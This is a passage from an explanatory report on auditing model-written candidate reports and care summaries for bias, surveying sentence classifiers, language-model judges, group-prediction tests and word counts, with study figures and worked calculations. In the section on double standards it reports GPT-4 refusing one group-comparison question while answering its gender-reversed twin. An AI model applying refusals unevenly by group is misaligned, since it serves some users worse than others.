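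### Facts left out

In the interview notes, the candidate explains that a project ran late because a supplier went bankrupt. The report on A says, "The candidate delivered the project three weeks late." The report on B says, "The candidate delivered the project three weeks late after a supplier went bankrupt." The sentence about A is accurate and neutral, and A's report has no sentence about the bankruptcy for a classifier to label. Gemma's care summaries contained omissions of this kind.

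Researchers have studied a closely related problem in news, called informational bias. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (van den Berg and Markert, 2020) gives an example from BASIL, a news dataset by Fan and colleagues. One sentence says that Mike Huckabee "was the longest-serving Arkansas governor, from 1996 to 2007". The annotators marked it as biased because it makes him look good in an article about his decision to run for president. In an article about old politicians losing touch with young voters, the same fact could make him look bad.

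Loaded wording is a poor guide to informational bias. Van den Berg and Markert counted 1,221 sentences in BASIL with informational bias and 448 with lexical bias, but only about 44 with both. A perfect detector of loaded words would therefore find fewer than 4% of the sentences with informational bias. Training on BABE or MBIC doesn't help much either. Lei and Huang (2024) point out in *Sentence-level Media Bias Analysis with Event Relation Graph* that annotators labelled the sentences in those datasets without seeing the rest of the article.

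van den Berg and Markert tested what kind of context would help. A RoBERTa model trained on single BASIL sentences found 41% of those with informational bias. When the researchers added information from three outlets' articles about the same event, the model found 50%. Outside quotations, where there are fewer verbal clues, the figure rose from 28% to 39%. Precision fell from 43% to 40%, so the improvement in F1 was small, from 0.42 to 0.44. Adding only the article itself made no significant difference, and adding neighbouring sentences made the results worse, probably because there was too little training data. Guo and Zhu (2022), in *Modeling Multi-level Context for Informational Bias Detection*, later combined neighbouring sentences, the full article and other outlets' coverage, and improved on earlier models.

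Human annotators also needed to compare articles. When Fan and colleagues' annotators disagreed about whether a detail was useful background or a biased aside, they checked whether the other outlets' articles included it. If one did, the detail was probably relevant. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes a tool that compares publishers on a larger scale by measuring how much attention each gives to different categories of news.

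Swapped pairs give an auditor a better comparison than rival newspapers do, because both reports in a pair come from the same notes. If the report on B mentions the bankruptcy and the report on A omits it, it's hard to argue that the bankruptcy was irrelevant to A.

### Order, emphasis and hedging

Two reports can contain the same sentences and leave different impressions. For example, a report on candidate A opens with "Two monthly reports were late" and mentions on the last page that "Sales rose by a fifth under this candidate". The report on candidate B swaps these two sentences. Any classifier that scores sentences separately will give both reports the same total score.

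Position also affects what a neutral sentence implies. Lei and Huang discuss an article in which Donald Trump says he dropped plans to moderate a debate to keep open the option of running as an independent. Another sentence states that he had considered running several times before and always decided against it. That sentence is factual, but next to his explanation it suggests that the stated reason isn't the real one. Lei and Huang built a model that maps how the events in an article relate, such as which came first and which caused which. On BASIL, this raised the F1 score for biased sentences from 0.46 to 0.52, and the model found 54% of them, up from 46%.

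Repetition is another form of emphasis. For *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), trained annotators read 50 news articles and marked passages that exploit readers' mental shortcuts. Of the 592 passages in the final set, 338 involved the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a claim more readily after seeing it several times. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time cannot detect that a claim about a candidate's "attitude" is appearing for the third time.

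Giving a model the whole text does not solve the problem by itself. Fettach and De Bie gave full articles to six leading language models. The models came close to human agreement on which kinds of trigger an article contained, but the best model's F1 score for locating the passages was only 0.22, compared with 0.50 between two annotators. The models tended to mark superficial cues. For example, under the study's rules, quoting an expert is a problem only if the expert's standing replaces evidence, which depends on the rest of the article. The models reported this problem in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the annotators' final set.

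Hedging works more like the contrast between supporting and leading. The report on A says, "The candidate appears to have the skills for a senior role." The report on B says, "The candidate has the skills for a senior role." A single "appears to" is ordinary caution, but if it occurs mainly in reports on A, readers will come away less sure of A's candidates. Islam included a measure of this in the study of climate messages:

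certainty = (certainty words − hedging words) ÷ (certainty words + hedging words)

The measure only counts words, so an auditor could apply it to candidate reports. A message with three instances of "will" and one "might" scores 0.5. Hedging was more common in messages for women and older people, but a classifier trained to find slanted news is unlikely to flag a careful "might".

### Verdicts and double standards

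Both reports say that the candidate passed every technical test and ran two successful product launches. The report on A concludes, "We recommend a junior post with close supervision." The report on B concludes, "We recommend a senior post." Either recommendation would be reasonable for some candidate. The recommendation for A is wrong because it doesn't follow from the evidence, which is in other sentences.

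Wan and colleagues compared each sentence of a letter with the whole biography, using a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, and treated sentences that did not follow as invented. These sentences were less agentic than the letters as a whole in ChatGPT's letters for women, and more positive and formal in its letters for men. One woman's letter said that her "infectious personality and positive attitude" made her a joy to work with, which the biography did not support. The check is limited because reference letters naturally contain opinions that no biography could prove. It also could not distinguish a recommendation for a junior post from one for a senior post, since both would fail as unsupported.

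A reader can detect a double standard only by comparing two texts. For example, candidates A and B each interrupt their interviewer twice. The report on A says, "Interrupting the interviewer suggested difficulty listening." The report on B says, "Interrupting the interviewer showed real enthusiasm for the subject." Each is a defensible reading of the behaviour, but applying the harsh one to A and the generous one to B is unfair.

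The Long Text Fairness Test measures double standards in essays. In *Large Language Models Still Exhibit Bias in Long Text*, Jeung, Jeon and colleagues (2024) asked five models to explain why one group is better than another at something, such as leadership, and then asked again with the groups reversed. The test has 11,948 prompts covering 14 topics and ten characteristics, including gender, race and age. A language model scored each essay's introduction, reasons and conclusion, then gave an overall score from 2 for strongly favouring the group named in the prompt to −1 for favouring the other group. Its scores matched the human consensus 90.6% of the time, about as often as two human annotators agreed with each other.

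If F(X, Y) is the average score when the prompt claims that X is better than Y, the test measures favouritism as:

favouritism towards X = F(X, Y) − F(Y, X)

A model that accepts or rejects both claims equally readily scores 0. Mistral averaged 0.56 when the prompt favoured Black people over white people and −0.28 when it favoured white people, a difference of 0.84. All five models favoured women over men. In one example, GPT-4 refused to explain why men are better at problem-solving but answered a similar question that favoured women. A sentence classifier might flag the generalisations in the answer and would pass the refusal, but neither label would show that the model had treated the two questions differently.

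An auditor who judges each essay separately can report an improvement even when a model's treatment of different groups has become less equal. When Jeung and colleagues told GPT-3.5 not to rely on stereotypes, the share of essays with an extreme score (2 or −1) fell from 78% to 47%, but the variation in how much it favoured different groups rose by 54%. The instruction reduced the share of extreme essays in four of the five models and increased the variation between groups in all five, though only barely in one.

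The prompts openly ask for group comparisons, and Jeung and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly measures explicit bias. The test doesn't show that these models would favour women in candidate reports. In the letter study, the differences favoured men, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a model favours the same group in every task.

### What sentence labels can still find

Sentence labels are still useful. If a report says that a candidate "whined about" the workload, a sentence classifier may well flag it. The firm should remove the phrase whatever the group averages are, because loaded wording does harm even when it is equally common in reports on both groups.

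The letter study is also a point in favour of sentence classifiers, because its agency classifier labelled sentences one at a time. The researchers found the disparity by choosing a relevant trait and comparing the share of sentences labelled with it in men's and women's letters, across thousands of letters. The same approach could work for hedging, or for how often reports describe candidates as leading rather than supporting. It can also reveal part of an omission, for example that one group's reports contain fewer sentences about achievements, though not which achievements are missing.

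A classifier that judges one sentence at a time would not catch the recommendation that doesn't fit the evidence or the late reports on the first page, because the necessary information is outside the sentence. Detecting these requires measures that use the whole report or its source.

Even where sentence labels could work, the result can depend on which trait the classifier measures. In LABE's example, the biographies of a man and a woman differ clearly in agency, but the sentiment classifier labelled both "positive". An auditor who had run only the formality classifier on ChatGPT's 6,028 letters would have found no significant difference at the 5% level.

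## Does the classifier itself react to gender, identity words or criticism?

A classifier can also produce a gap that isn't in the reports. In a swapped-pair audit, one set of reports contains "he" and the other "she". If the classifier scores sentences with "she" lower, the group averages will differ even if the language model treated both groups alike. Collecting more reports doesn't correct this bias.

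### Feedback on medical students

The clearest example comes from assessments written by people. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* (Gin, ten Cate and colleagues, 2024) studied 24,187 feedback notes on 552 students at a US medical school. After a supervisor watched a student examine a patient or present a case, one of the two wrote a note on the feedback and rated how independently the student had worked. The notes averaged 37 words, and students wrote 85% of them.

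The researchers wanted to know whether the tone of the notes differed between men and women. They took a version of BERT trained on medical publications and fine-tuned it on film reviews that people had labelled as positive or negative. The classifier then estimated the probability that each note's tone was positive.

They also found that the classifier scored text with female pronouns about 5 points lower than text with male pronouns, and text with gender-neutral pronouns about 10 points lower. The gaps appeared with both collections of film reviews they used for training. Rickman excluded a sentiment classifier from his study of care summaries for a similar fault, but the difference he found was less than one point on this scale.

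To remove the effect, Gin and colleagues replaced the gendered pronouns in the film reviews with neutral ones, retrained the classifier, and made the same replacement in the feedback notes. They then used a statistical model to compare the scores, adjusting for factors such as the type of task and the medical specialty. Notes about men were still more positive, but only by 1.3 points, with a margin of error of 1.2. The original classifier's reaction to female pronouns was about four times as large as this difference.

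Gin and colleagues write that this artefact would have masked the biases they wanted to study. In the simplest case, every note about a woman uses "she", every note about a man uses "he", and the classifier's reaction adds to the real difference:

measured gap = real gap + classifier's reaction

The table shows what a reaction of −5 points would do to several real gaps. All figures are women's average score minus men's.

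| Real gap | Measured gap | Effect of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | Creates a gap |
| −1.3 | −6.3 | Enlarges it |
| +5 | 0 | Hides it |
| +1.3 | −3.7 | Reverses it |

Some real notes refer to the student as "they", which lowered the original classifier's score by 10 points. If half the notes about men used "they" and all the notes about women used "she", both groups would lose 5 points on average, and the artefact would happen to cancel out in the comparison.

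The remaining gap, 1.3 points overall, was statistically significant in the notes students wrote (1.3 ± 1.0) but not in those supervisors wrote (1.4 ± 2.0). However, the two gaps are almost the same size, and the supervisors' margin of error is wider at least partly because they wrote far fewer notes. This weakens Gin and colleagues' suggestion that the school's work on diversity may explain why they found no bias among supervisors. Since students wrote most of the notes, the overall gap may also reflect how women record feedback about themselves. The average independence rating was identical for men and women.

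### Identity words and dialect

Researchers had found such reactions in toxicity and sentiment classifiers years earlier. In the best-known example, Perspective API gave a high toxicity score to the harmless sentence "I am a gay man". *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) summarises the explanation: many training comments used "gay" as an insult, so the model learned to associate the word itself with toxicity.

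*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) was the largest early test of sentiment tools. Fifty teams submitted 219 entries to a competition to predict the strength of sentiment or emotion in tweets. Each team also had to score 8,640 extra sentences without knowing what they were for. The researchers built these sentences from 11 templates, so that pairs differed only in a name or a gendered word, as in "This man made me feel angry" and "This woman made me feel angry".

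Of the 36 entries that predicted sentiment, 22 consistently gave the women's sentences more positive scores, 9 gave the men's more positive scores, and 5 showed no significant difference. For race, 29 gave more positive scores to sentences with European American names and 4 to those with African American names. The differences averaged no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, but one pair of sentences differed by 0.34.

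Most of these sentiment tools favoured women, but Gin and colleagues' tool favoured men, so an auditor can't assume which gender a classifier will favour. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a tool is unbiased, since most of the entries without a significant gender difference had done badly at the competition's main task.

Davidson and colleagues tested whether classifiers react to dialect. They trained a simple classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets, then ran all five on tweets from two groups of users. The first group's language resembled that of Black Americans, and the second's resembled that of white Americans. The classifier trained on one widely used collection labelled 17% of the first group's tweets offensive and 6.5% of the second's. For hate speech, the figures were 5% and 2%.

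The two groups tweeted about different things, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in content. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same slur or insult. The gap narrowed in most cases, but it didn't go away. Dialect should matter less in model-written reports, which are usually in standard English, but it could affect the scores of reports that quote a person's own words.

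### What newer classifiers have fixed

Some newer tools react less strongly, but none of the evidence shows that the problem is solved. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. In one experiment, they replaced words for minority groups with words for the corresponding majority group and compared the scores. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher for hate on average than the same sentences with the majority-group word. The effects for women and Black people were fairly small, and words for Latino people often scored lower than the word for white people. OpenAI's service appeared to be the least biased overall.

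Google's service did particularly badly on one set of 400 statements about Jewish people. Only half were toxic, but it flagged 385, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. An auditor who used it to compare care summaries of Jewish and Christian residents might find a large gap just because the summaries of Jewish residents mention the synagogue.

Jigsaw had published Perspective API's early failures and run a public competition to reduce them, and the tool had improved. In the audit, it flagged only 1.2% of harmless statements in ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements about minorities. But it also missed 75% of the hateful ones, so at the threshold the researchers used, it raised few false alarms partly because it flagged so little. Across the five services, positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" helped hateful statements escape detection, and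 reports can patronise people in similar words.

Once Perspective API closes, the open classifier Detoxify is the obvious replacement. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues point out that Detoxify was trained on data Jigsaw released for its competitions, and that Detoxify's documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities.

The classifiers generally reacted more strongly to identity words in harmless sentences than in hateful ones. A hateful sentence already scores close to the maximum, so one more word can't add much. Kiritchenko and Mohammad found a similar but smaller pattern in sentiment tools, whose scores tended to differ more by gender in sentences without emotional words. This is a problem for auditing reports, because most sentences in a report are neutral.

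*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models on 300 social media posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use among themselves with pride or affection. Members of those communities had labelled each post as reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with these labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though it was built to check requests to chatbots, not social media posts.

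An auditor can tell a general-purpose model in the prompt what counts as bias, which seems like an advantage. When Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed more with the community labels, but Llama 3 did worse. The models also repeated the wording of the definitions in their explanations, whichever label they chose, so an explanation that cites the auditor's definition is weak evidence that the model applied it. The general-purpose models tested are now old, and current ones may do better. Reclaimed slurs are also rare in reference letters. Still, the result shows that a model can react to a word and misjudge how it is used, even with instructions.

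### Criticism that looks like bias

A fair assessment often has to criticise, but in the medical school study the classifier tended to score praise as positive and constructive comments as negative. The students' notes scored 5.3 points lower than the supervisors', apparently because supervisors often mixed praise with their criticism. One supervisor began with "Good job", advised the student to leave less important details out of the presentation, and ended with "Great start!" A student's note on a similar presentation gave much the same advice as a list of points to work on.

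A lower score did not necessarily mean a worse assessment. In the notes that students wrote, suggestions for improving clinical reasoning tended to go with higher independence ratings. If a language model put more praise around its criticism of one group, a sentiment classifier would probably find a gap even if the criticism was the same. The gap would reflect a real difference in politeness, but not in how the reports judged people's work.

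A more serious mistake that a news-bias classifier can make is to treat an accurate account of bad behaviour as slanted. Menzner and Leidner (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 to find biased sentences in the news dataset MBIC, in *Experiments in News Bias Detection with Pre-Trained Neural Transformers*. One sentence said that hundreds of white nationalists had lined the streets of Charlottesville, some waving Confederate and Nazi flags. The dataset labels it unbiased, but a model gave it a bias score of 0.7 on the grounds that mentioning the symbols could portray the group negatively. Another sentence reported a Gallup poll in which women were still more likely than men to do the laundry and cook. A model scored it 0.9 for gender bias, though it only described an inequality.

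The researchers say that this happened occasionally when sentences objectively described criminal or unethical acts. They suspect that the models could not reliably tell a biased statement from a statement about bias, or a writer's own claim from one the writer was reporting. They didn't count these cases separately, but their overall results show how readily the models flagged neutral sentences:

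| | Neutral sentences flagged | Biased sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one sentence at a time | 69% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5, ten at a time | 86% | 95% |
| GPT-4, one sentence at a time | 78% | 99% |
| GPT-4, ten at a time | 26% | 73% |
| Llama 2, one sentence at a time | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 2, ten at a time | 45% | 57% |

GPT-4 flagged three times as many neutral sentences when it received them one at a time as when it received them in batches of ten. The sentences in a batch did not come from the same article, so they gave no useful context. Menzner and Leidner had suggested that a model might judge a sentence relative to the others in the prompt. If so, whether the model flags a criticism in a report could depend on which other sentences the auditor sends with it.

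These models date from 2023, and some of the dataset's labels are debatable, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. But smaller classifiers trained on news make similar mistakes. The word "illegal", for example, added an average of 0.14 to bias-detector's score in the false alarms that Ghosh examined, compared with 0.35 in correct flags. A report may need to say that a candidate made an illegal payment or that a resident hit a carer.

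If bias classifiers often flag sentences that criticise someone, the effect on an audit depends on who gets criticised. Where one group has actually missed more deadlines, accurate reports will criticise that group more, and the classifier may flag this as bias.

The candidates in a swapped pair have the same failings, but the language model may still state them more plainly for one group. Suppose the recruitment firm's 100 reports on group A contain 60 patronising sentences and 40 plain, accurate criticisms, the 100 reports on group B contain 20 and 80, and the classifier flags 30% of each kind and nothing else. It will flag 18 patronising sentences and 12 criticisms for A, and 6 and 24 for B, a total of 30 for each group. The audit would show no difference, even though the model patronised A's candidates more and was less frank about their failings.

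If the model had instead been franker about A, with 80 criticisms against 40 for B, A would have 42 flags in total and B would have 18. That gap of 24 would be twice the 12 flags that came from patronising sentences.

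## Do other ways of measuring work better on whole reports?

An auditor can also ask a language model to judge the reports, train a classifier to guess which group a report is about, or count words and themes. All three methods can use the whole report, and training a classifier this way or counting words and themes doesn't require anyone to decide which sentences are biased.

### A language model as judge

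A language model used as a judge gets a text to score and instructions on what counts as bias. The prompt can include the full report, the interview notes behind it or both reports in a swapped pair. The judge then has the information it needs to detect a missing fact or a double standard, but it may not use it well.

In an early test, *Decoding Biases* (Kumar, Sahay and colleagues, 2024) had Llama 3 write roughly 500 prompts meant to provoke gender bias, and a version of each with the genders swapped. Six language models answered both versions, and GPT-4o scored every answer from 0 (no bias) to 5 (extreme bias). Each model's gap score was the average difference between the two scores in a pair.

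A judge can detect differences in bias that sentiment scores miss. Given a prompt in which a boy was naturally more inclined towards science than a girl, Llama 2 produced an objection to the generalisation. When the boy and girl were swapped, it produced phrases for expressing the idea. The two answers had almost identical sentiment scores, 0.99 and 0.995, but the judge gave them bias scores of 0 and 3.

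Crowd workers then compared about 100 pairs of answers per model and said whether the two answers conveyed different ideas.

| Model | Pairs that people found different | Judge's gap score | Sentiment gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 26.1% | 0.69 | 0.202 |
| Llama 2 13B | 15.2% | 0.67 | 0.183 |
| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 0.67 | 0.216 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.3% | 0.59 | 0.246 |
| Llama 2 70B | 9.1% | 0.56 | 0.165 |
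| GPT-4 | 5.1% | 0.52 | 0.203 |

The judge's gap scores ranked the models in the same order as the human comparisons did, apart from one tie, while the sentiment gaps did not. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because three of the six models were within about half a percentage point of one another in the human comparisons, so their order could be due to chance. The researchers also picked pairs on which the judge and the sentiment tool disagreed, instead of choosing pairs at random.

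The judge's average scores would have hidden these differences. Mistral's answers averaged 0.88 for both the male and the female prompts, but its gap score was 0.67. The gap score must therefore ignore the direction of each difference. Like other absolute gaps, it also includes some random variation.

People find it hard to score bias in a single text. When Kumar and colleagues had crowd workers rate individual answers, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement similar to Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.01 and 0.20. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports similar difficulties, although its judge's scores generally rose with the human scores.

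More specific questions may help. In *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025), two judges answered three questions about 100 whole narratives, and four people labelled the same texts. The judges matched the human majority between 69% and 86% of the time. They did best on how a story allocated status and worst on who the main character was. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, gave 188 of 200 responses the same stereotype label on a second run, and it agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other.

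Judging two texts together suits an audit of swapped pairs better than judging each one separately. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a judge agreed with human evaluators on 97 of 100 pairs of explanations written for male and female users. That figure is impressive only if a fair number of the pairs differed, because otherwise a judge that always answered "no difference" would also score well.

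Judges also have known faults, including a tendency to favour text because of its position in the prompt and a preference for their own writing (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). An auditor can deal with the position effect by running each pair in both orders. The preference for their own writing matters less if the same language model wrote both reports. A judge may also react to gender words themselves, as some sentiment classifiers do. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) checks for this by replacing those words with neutral ones and scoring the texts again.

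### Judges against trained classifiers

*Evaluating LLMs for Demographic-Targeted Social Bias Detection* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared language-model judges with smaller classifiers fine-tuned for the task. The study combined twelve English datasets into 46,781 texts labelled for bias against nine kinds of target, including gender, race and age. The judges received a written policy, with or without labelled examples. The classifiers trained on other texts from the same datasets.

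The last column below gives the shrinkage factor from the earlier calculations, again assuming equal error rates for both groups.

| Model | Unbiased texts flagged | Biased texts missed | F1 | Share of gap left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v2-XL, fine-tuned | 23% | 5% | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Llama Guard 3, ten examples | 19% | 36% | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ten examples | 56% | 5% | 0.89 | 0.40 |
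| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 53% | 15% | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten examples | 75% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.23 |

The general-purpose judges flagged between 53% and 78% of the unbiased texts, even though the policy listed texts that question or discuss a stereotype as acceptable. Their F1 scores look respectable because most of the test texts were biased (about 74%, judging by the published error rates). Flagging every text would have given an F1 of 0.85, which none of the four judges reached without examples. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, had the lowest F1 in the table but would preserve more of a gap than Llama 3.1 70B.

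These results don't settle which method is better for candidate reports. Most of the texts were short, so the judges had little context to use, and the classifiers had the advantage of training on similar material. The judges were released in 2024, and newer ones may raise fewer false alarms. Both methods also missed some kinds of bias more often than others. Miss rates varied between targets by up to 21 percentage points for the fine-tuned DeBERTa and up to 27 for Llama 3.1 70B with ten examples. An auditor therefore can't assume that a larger measured gap for gender than for nationality means more gender bias.

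The judges took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds per text, while the fastest classifier took 0.013 seconds. For the recruitment firm's 8,000 sentences, the larger Llama would take about 80 minutes and that classifier less than two. A judge that compares whole reports needs only 200 calls to cover all 100 pairs in both orders, though each call includes much more text.

### When typos look like bias

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether spelling mistakes change a judge's verdict. The researchers started with 42 questions that invite a stereotype. In one, two employees are working a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is "Who lacked the stamina?" They filled in 91 pairs of names to make 3,822 items, and Llama 3.1 wrote a response to each. About half of the responses supported neither person.

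Four judges decided which person each response supported, if either. The researchers then added errors and asked again. They counted a verdict for either person as biased and "neither" as neutral. The table shows how many verdicts changed when each word of three or more letters had a 30% chance of a typo, which the researchers consider close to real user text.

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Ratio |
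|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 120 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 1.3 |

The ratio of 120 is so large partly because only 2 verdicts changed from biased to neutral. The 240 new biased verdicts are more informative, since they make up about 11% of the responses that Llama had first judged neutral, compared with under 2% for GPT-5.4. Adding informal spelling ("da" for "the") and removing punctuation raised Llama's count to 288, and no verdicts changed the other way. GPT-5.4 then changed slightly more verdicts to neutral (38) than to biased (28), a difference small enough to be chance.

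Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must weigh the whole text to reach a neutral verdict but can reach a biased one from a single readable fragment. They didn't test this explanation. They also didn't check whether the person chosen was the target of the stereotype, so a "biased" verdict only means that the judge chose a person. The judges may partly have been matching misspelled names to the two options.

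Language models rarely make typos, but their reports may quote typos from a candidate's emails or a carer's hurried notes. If reports on group A contained more of these quotations, a judge model that is sensitive to typos could rate those reports as more biased because of the typos alone. Small open models like Llama 3.1 8B are also the ones an auditor might run on an office computer to keep care records confidential.

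### Guessing the group from the text

If a language model writes about two groups in the same way, a classifier shouldn't be able to tell which group a report is about once names, pronouns and similar clues are removed. *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services* (Wang, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to test how a model addresses people rather than how it assesses them, but the same steps would work for reports.

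1. They wrote emails to librarians from invented patrons. The names signalled sex and one of six racial or ethnic groups in equal numbers, and a line at the end gave the patron's role, such as undergraduate or faculty member. Six language models answered the emails in five runs, which produced about 2,500 replies per model (1,976 for Gemini).
2. They masked titles such as "Mr." and "Ms." in the replies, since these would give away the patron's sex.
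3. They turned each reply into a list of numbers, one for each of 60 or 120 representative words. The method, TF-IDF, gives more weight to a word that is frequent in one reply but rare in the others. In its basic form, weight = uses in this reply × log(all replies ÷ replies containing the word).
4. They trained three types of classifier on four of the runs and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until every run had been the test set once.
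5. They compared the average accuracy with chance, which is 50% for two sexes and 16.7% for six groups. With 18 tests for each attribute, they required a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 18, or about 0.0028.
6. Where a classifier beat chance, they used a regression to find out which words were responsible.

For the patron's sex, only one of the 18 results was significant, an accuracy of 55.0% on Llama 3.1's replies. The word "dear" explained it, appearing in 66.2% of replies to women and 48.4% of replies to men. For race, the only significant result was an accuracy of 18.6%, also on Llama's replies, and no single word explained it. For the patron's role, at least two of the three classifiers beat chance on every model's replies, and accuracy on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reached 54.4%.

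The results for role show that the test can detect large differences, and that a difference need not be unfair. For example, the models used the word "research" more often when writing to faculty than to undergraduates, which may simply suit the reader.

The classifiers can also miss simple patterns. Guessing "woman" whenever a reply from Llama contained "dear", and "man" otherwise, would be right for 66.2% of the women and 51.6% of the men, or 58.9% overall. That is more accurate than any of the three classifiers, so accuracy near 50% shows only that these classifiers couldn't tell women from men using these words.

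A follow-up by Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, suggests that word choice matters too. It used the 50 most frequent content words and three of the same language models. The academic-library replies are probably the same texts as in the earlier study, since their average lengths match exactly. On Llama's replies, accuracy for sex fell from 55.0% to 53.6% with logistic regression but rose from 52.3% to 55.8% with XGBoost, a method based on decision trees. The result for race was no longer significant. The researchers call the test "a necessary first screen" because replies with the same vocabulary can still differ in accuracy or depth.

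### Running the test on reports

An auditor has to remove names, pronouns and words like "husband" and "sorority" as well as titles, because a classifier could use them to identify the group and reach high accuracy even if the assessments were the same. The follow-up study left patrons' names in the replies, although few names would have been among the 50 most frequent words.

With swapped pairs, both reports on a candidate must be in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the classifier could learn from one report that a particular product launch indicates group A, and then wrongly assign the other report in the pair to A. This could push accuracy below 50% and hide a real difference.

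Sample size matters as well. For the recruitment firm's 200 reports, the typical chance variation in accuracy is roughly:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 200) = 3.5 percentage points

The classifier would need about 57% accuracy to make chance an unlikely explanation, so a signal as weak as the one in Llama's replies could easily go unnoticed.

When groups differ in size, a classifier can exceed 50% accuracy by always guessing the larger one. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (Alexander, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained classifiers on 8,992 letters for applicants to a US medical residency programme, after replacing explicit gender words. The paper presents an accuracy of up to 68% as evidence that the letters still revealed gender. But 69% of the letters were about men, so always guessing "male" would have been right slightly more often. Macro-F1, which the paper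 also uses, is a better measure here because always guessing "male" would score only 0.41.

A related test predicts a rating instead of the group. Liu, Dubosh and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Group-level Gender Bias in Professional Evaluations*, studied 3,162 comments on medical students, each with a rating from 0 to 3. They removed names, changed gendered pronouns to "they" and fine-tuned BERT to predict the rating from the comment. They then compared the errors for men and women:

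error = actual rating − predicted rating

If women's ratings were consistently higher than those predicted from their comments, the comments would be less favourable than the ratings. The researchers found no significant difference (p = 0.517). However, the rounded predictions were right only 46% of the time, compared with about 45% for always choosing the most common rating. Human annotators were right only 51% of the time. The ratings were evidently hard to predict from the comments, so the test had little chance of finding a mismatch. It could be more useful for candidate reports in which the recommendation should follow closely from the text.

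### Counting words and themes

Word counts are the simplest alternative. The auditor lists words for a theme, such as leadership, and compares how often they appear in each group's reports. Studies often express the result as an odds ratio. In the care summaries, word counts showed differences that barely appeared in the classifier scores.

Suppose leadership words appear in 30 of the recruitment firm's 100 reports on group A and in 50 of the 100 on group B.

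| | With leadership words | Without | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30 | 70 | 30 ÷ 70 = 0.43 |
| Group B | 50 | 50 | 50 ÷ 50 = 1.00 |

odds ratio = 0.43 ÷ 1.00 = 0.43

A ratio of 1 would mean that the words were equally common in both groups' reports, and a ratio below 1 means that they were less common in A's. A's reports contained them 60% as often (30 ÷ 50), not 43% as often.

Swapped pairs allow a more sensitive comparison. Suppose that, out of 100 pairs, both reports contain leadership words in 25, neither does in 45, only A's does in 5 and only B's does in 25. If the differences were random, the 30 pairs that differ should split about evenly. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 5 to 25 would be about 1 in 3,000. If the auditor ignored the pairing, the same totals would give a chance of about 1 in 250.

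Liu and colleagues counted 16 themes in the comments about medical students. Words about family and children appeared in 8.3% of comments on men and 18.4% of those on women, an odds ratio of 0.40. This was the only significant difference after they corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, 16 independent tests at the 5% level would have a 56% chance of producing at least one false positive. The comments were about different students, not swapped pairs, so some of the gap could come from differences in the students' work, for example if more of the women treated children.

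Odds ratios are easy to misread. In the first library study, Wang and colleagues write that "dear" made a reply about 2,700 times more likely to be classified as addressed to a woman. That number comes from a regression coefficient for one full unit of TF-IDF weight. The odds ratio from the raw percentages is only 2.1.

Some studies count words instead of reports. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) uses this method to compare reference letters for men and women. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) similarly counts adjectives in model-written text on matched résumés. In one comparison, words for warmth made up 4.6% of GPT-4o-mini's adjectives for men with Arab names and 6.7% for women with Arab names.

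Word counts can also show little or no difference. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by language models. That result applies only to the words on its lists. Comparing the frequency of every word, as Rickman did, can reveal patterns in words that nobody thought to list, but it requires a stricter correction for chance. Counting also ignores meaning, so "never led a team" counts as a use of "led" unless the auditor handles negation separately.

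All of these comparisons need a measure of how much a model's reports vary from run to run. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) measured this variation by having models give feedback on the same 300 unchanged essays again. The recruitment firm could likewise generate each report on A twice. Differences between A's and B's reports would then count only if they were larger than the differences between the two versions for A. The repeated reports would also show how much of a judge's absolute gap score is noise.

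### Which method can find which bias

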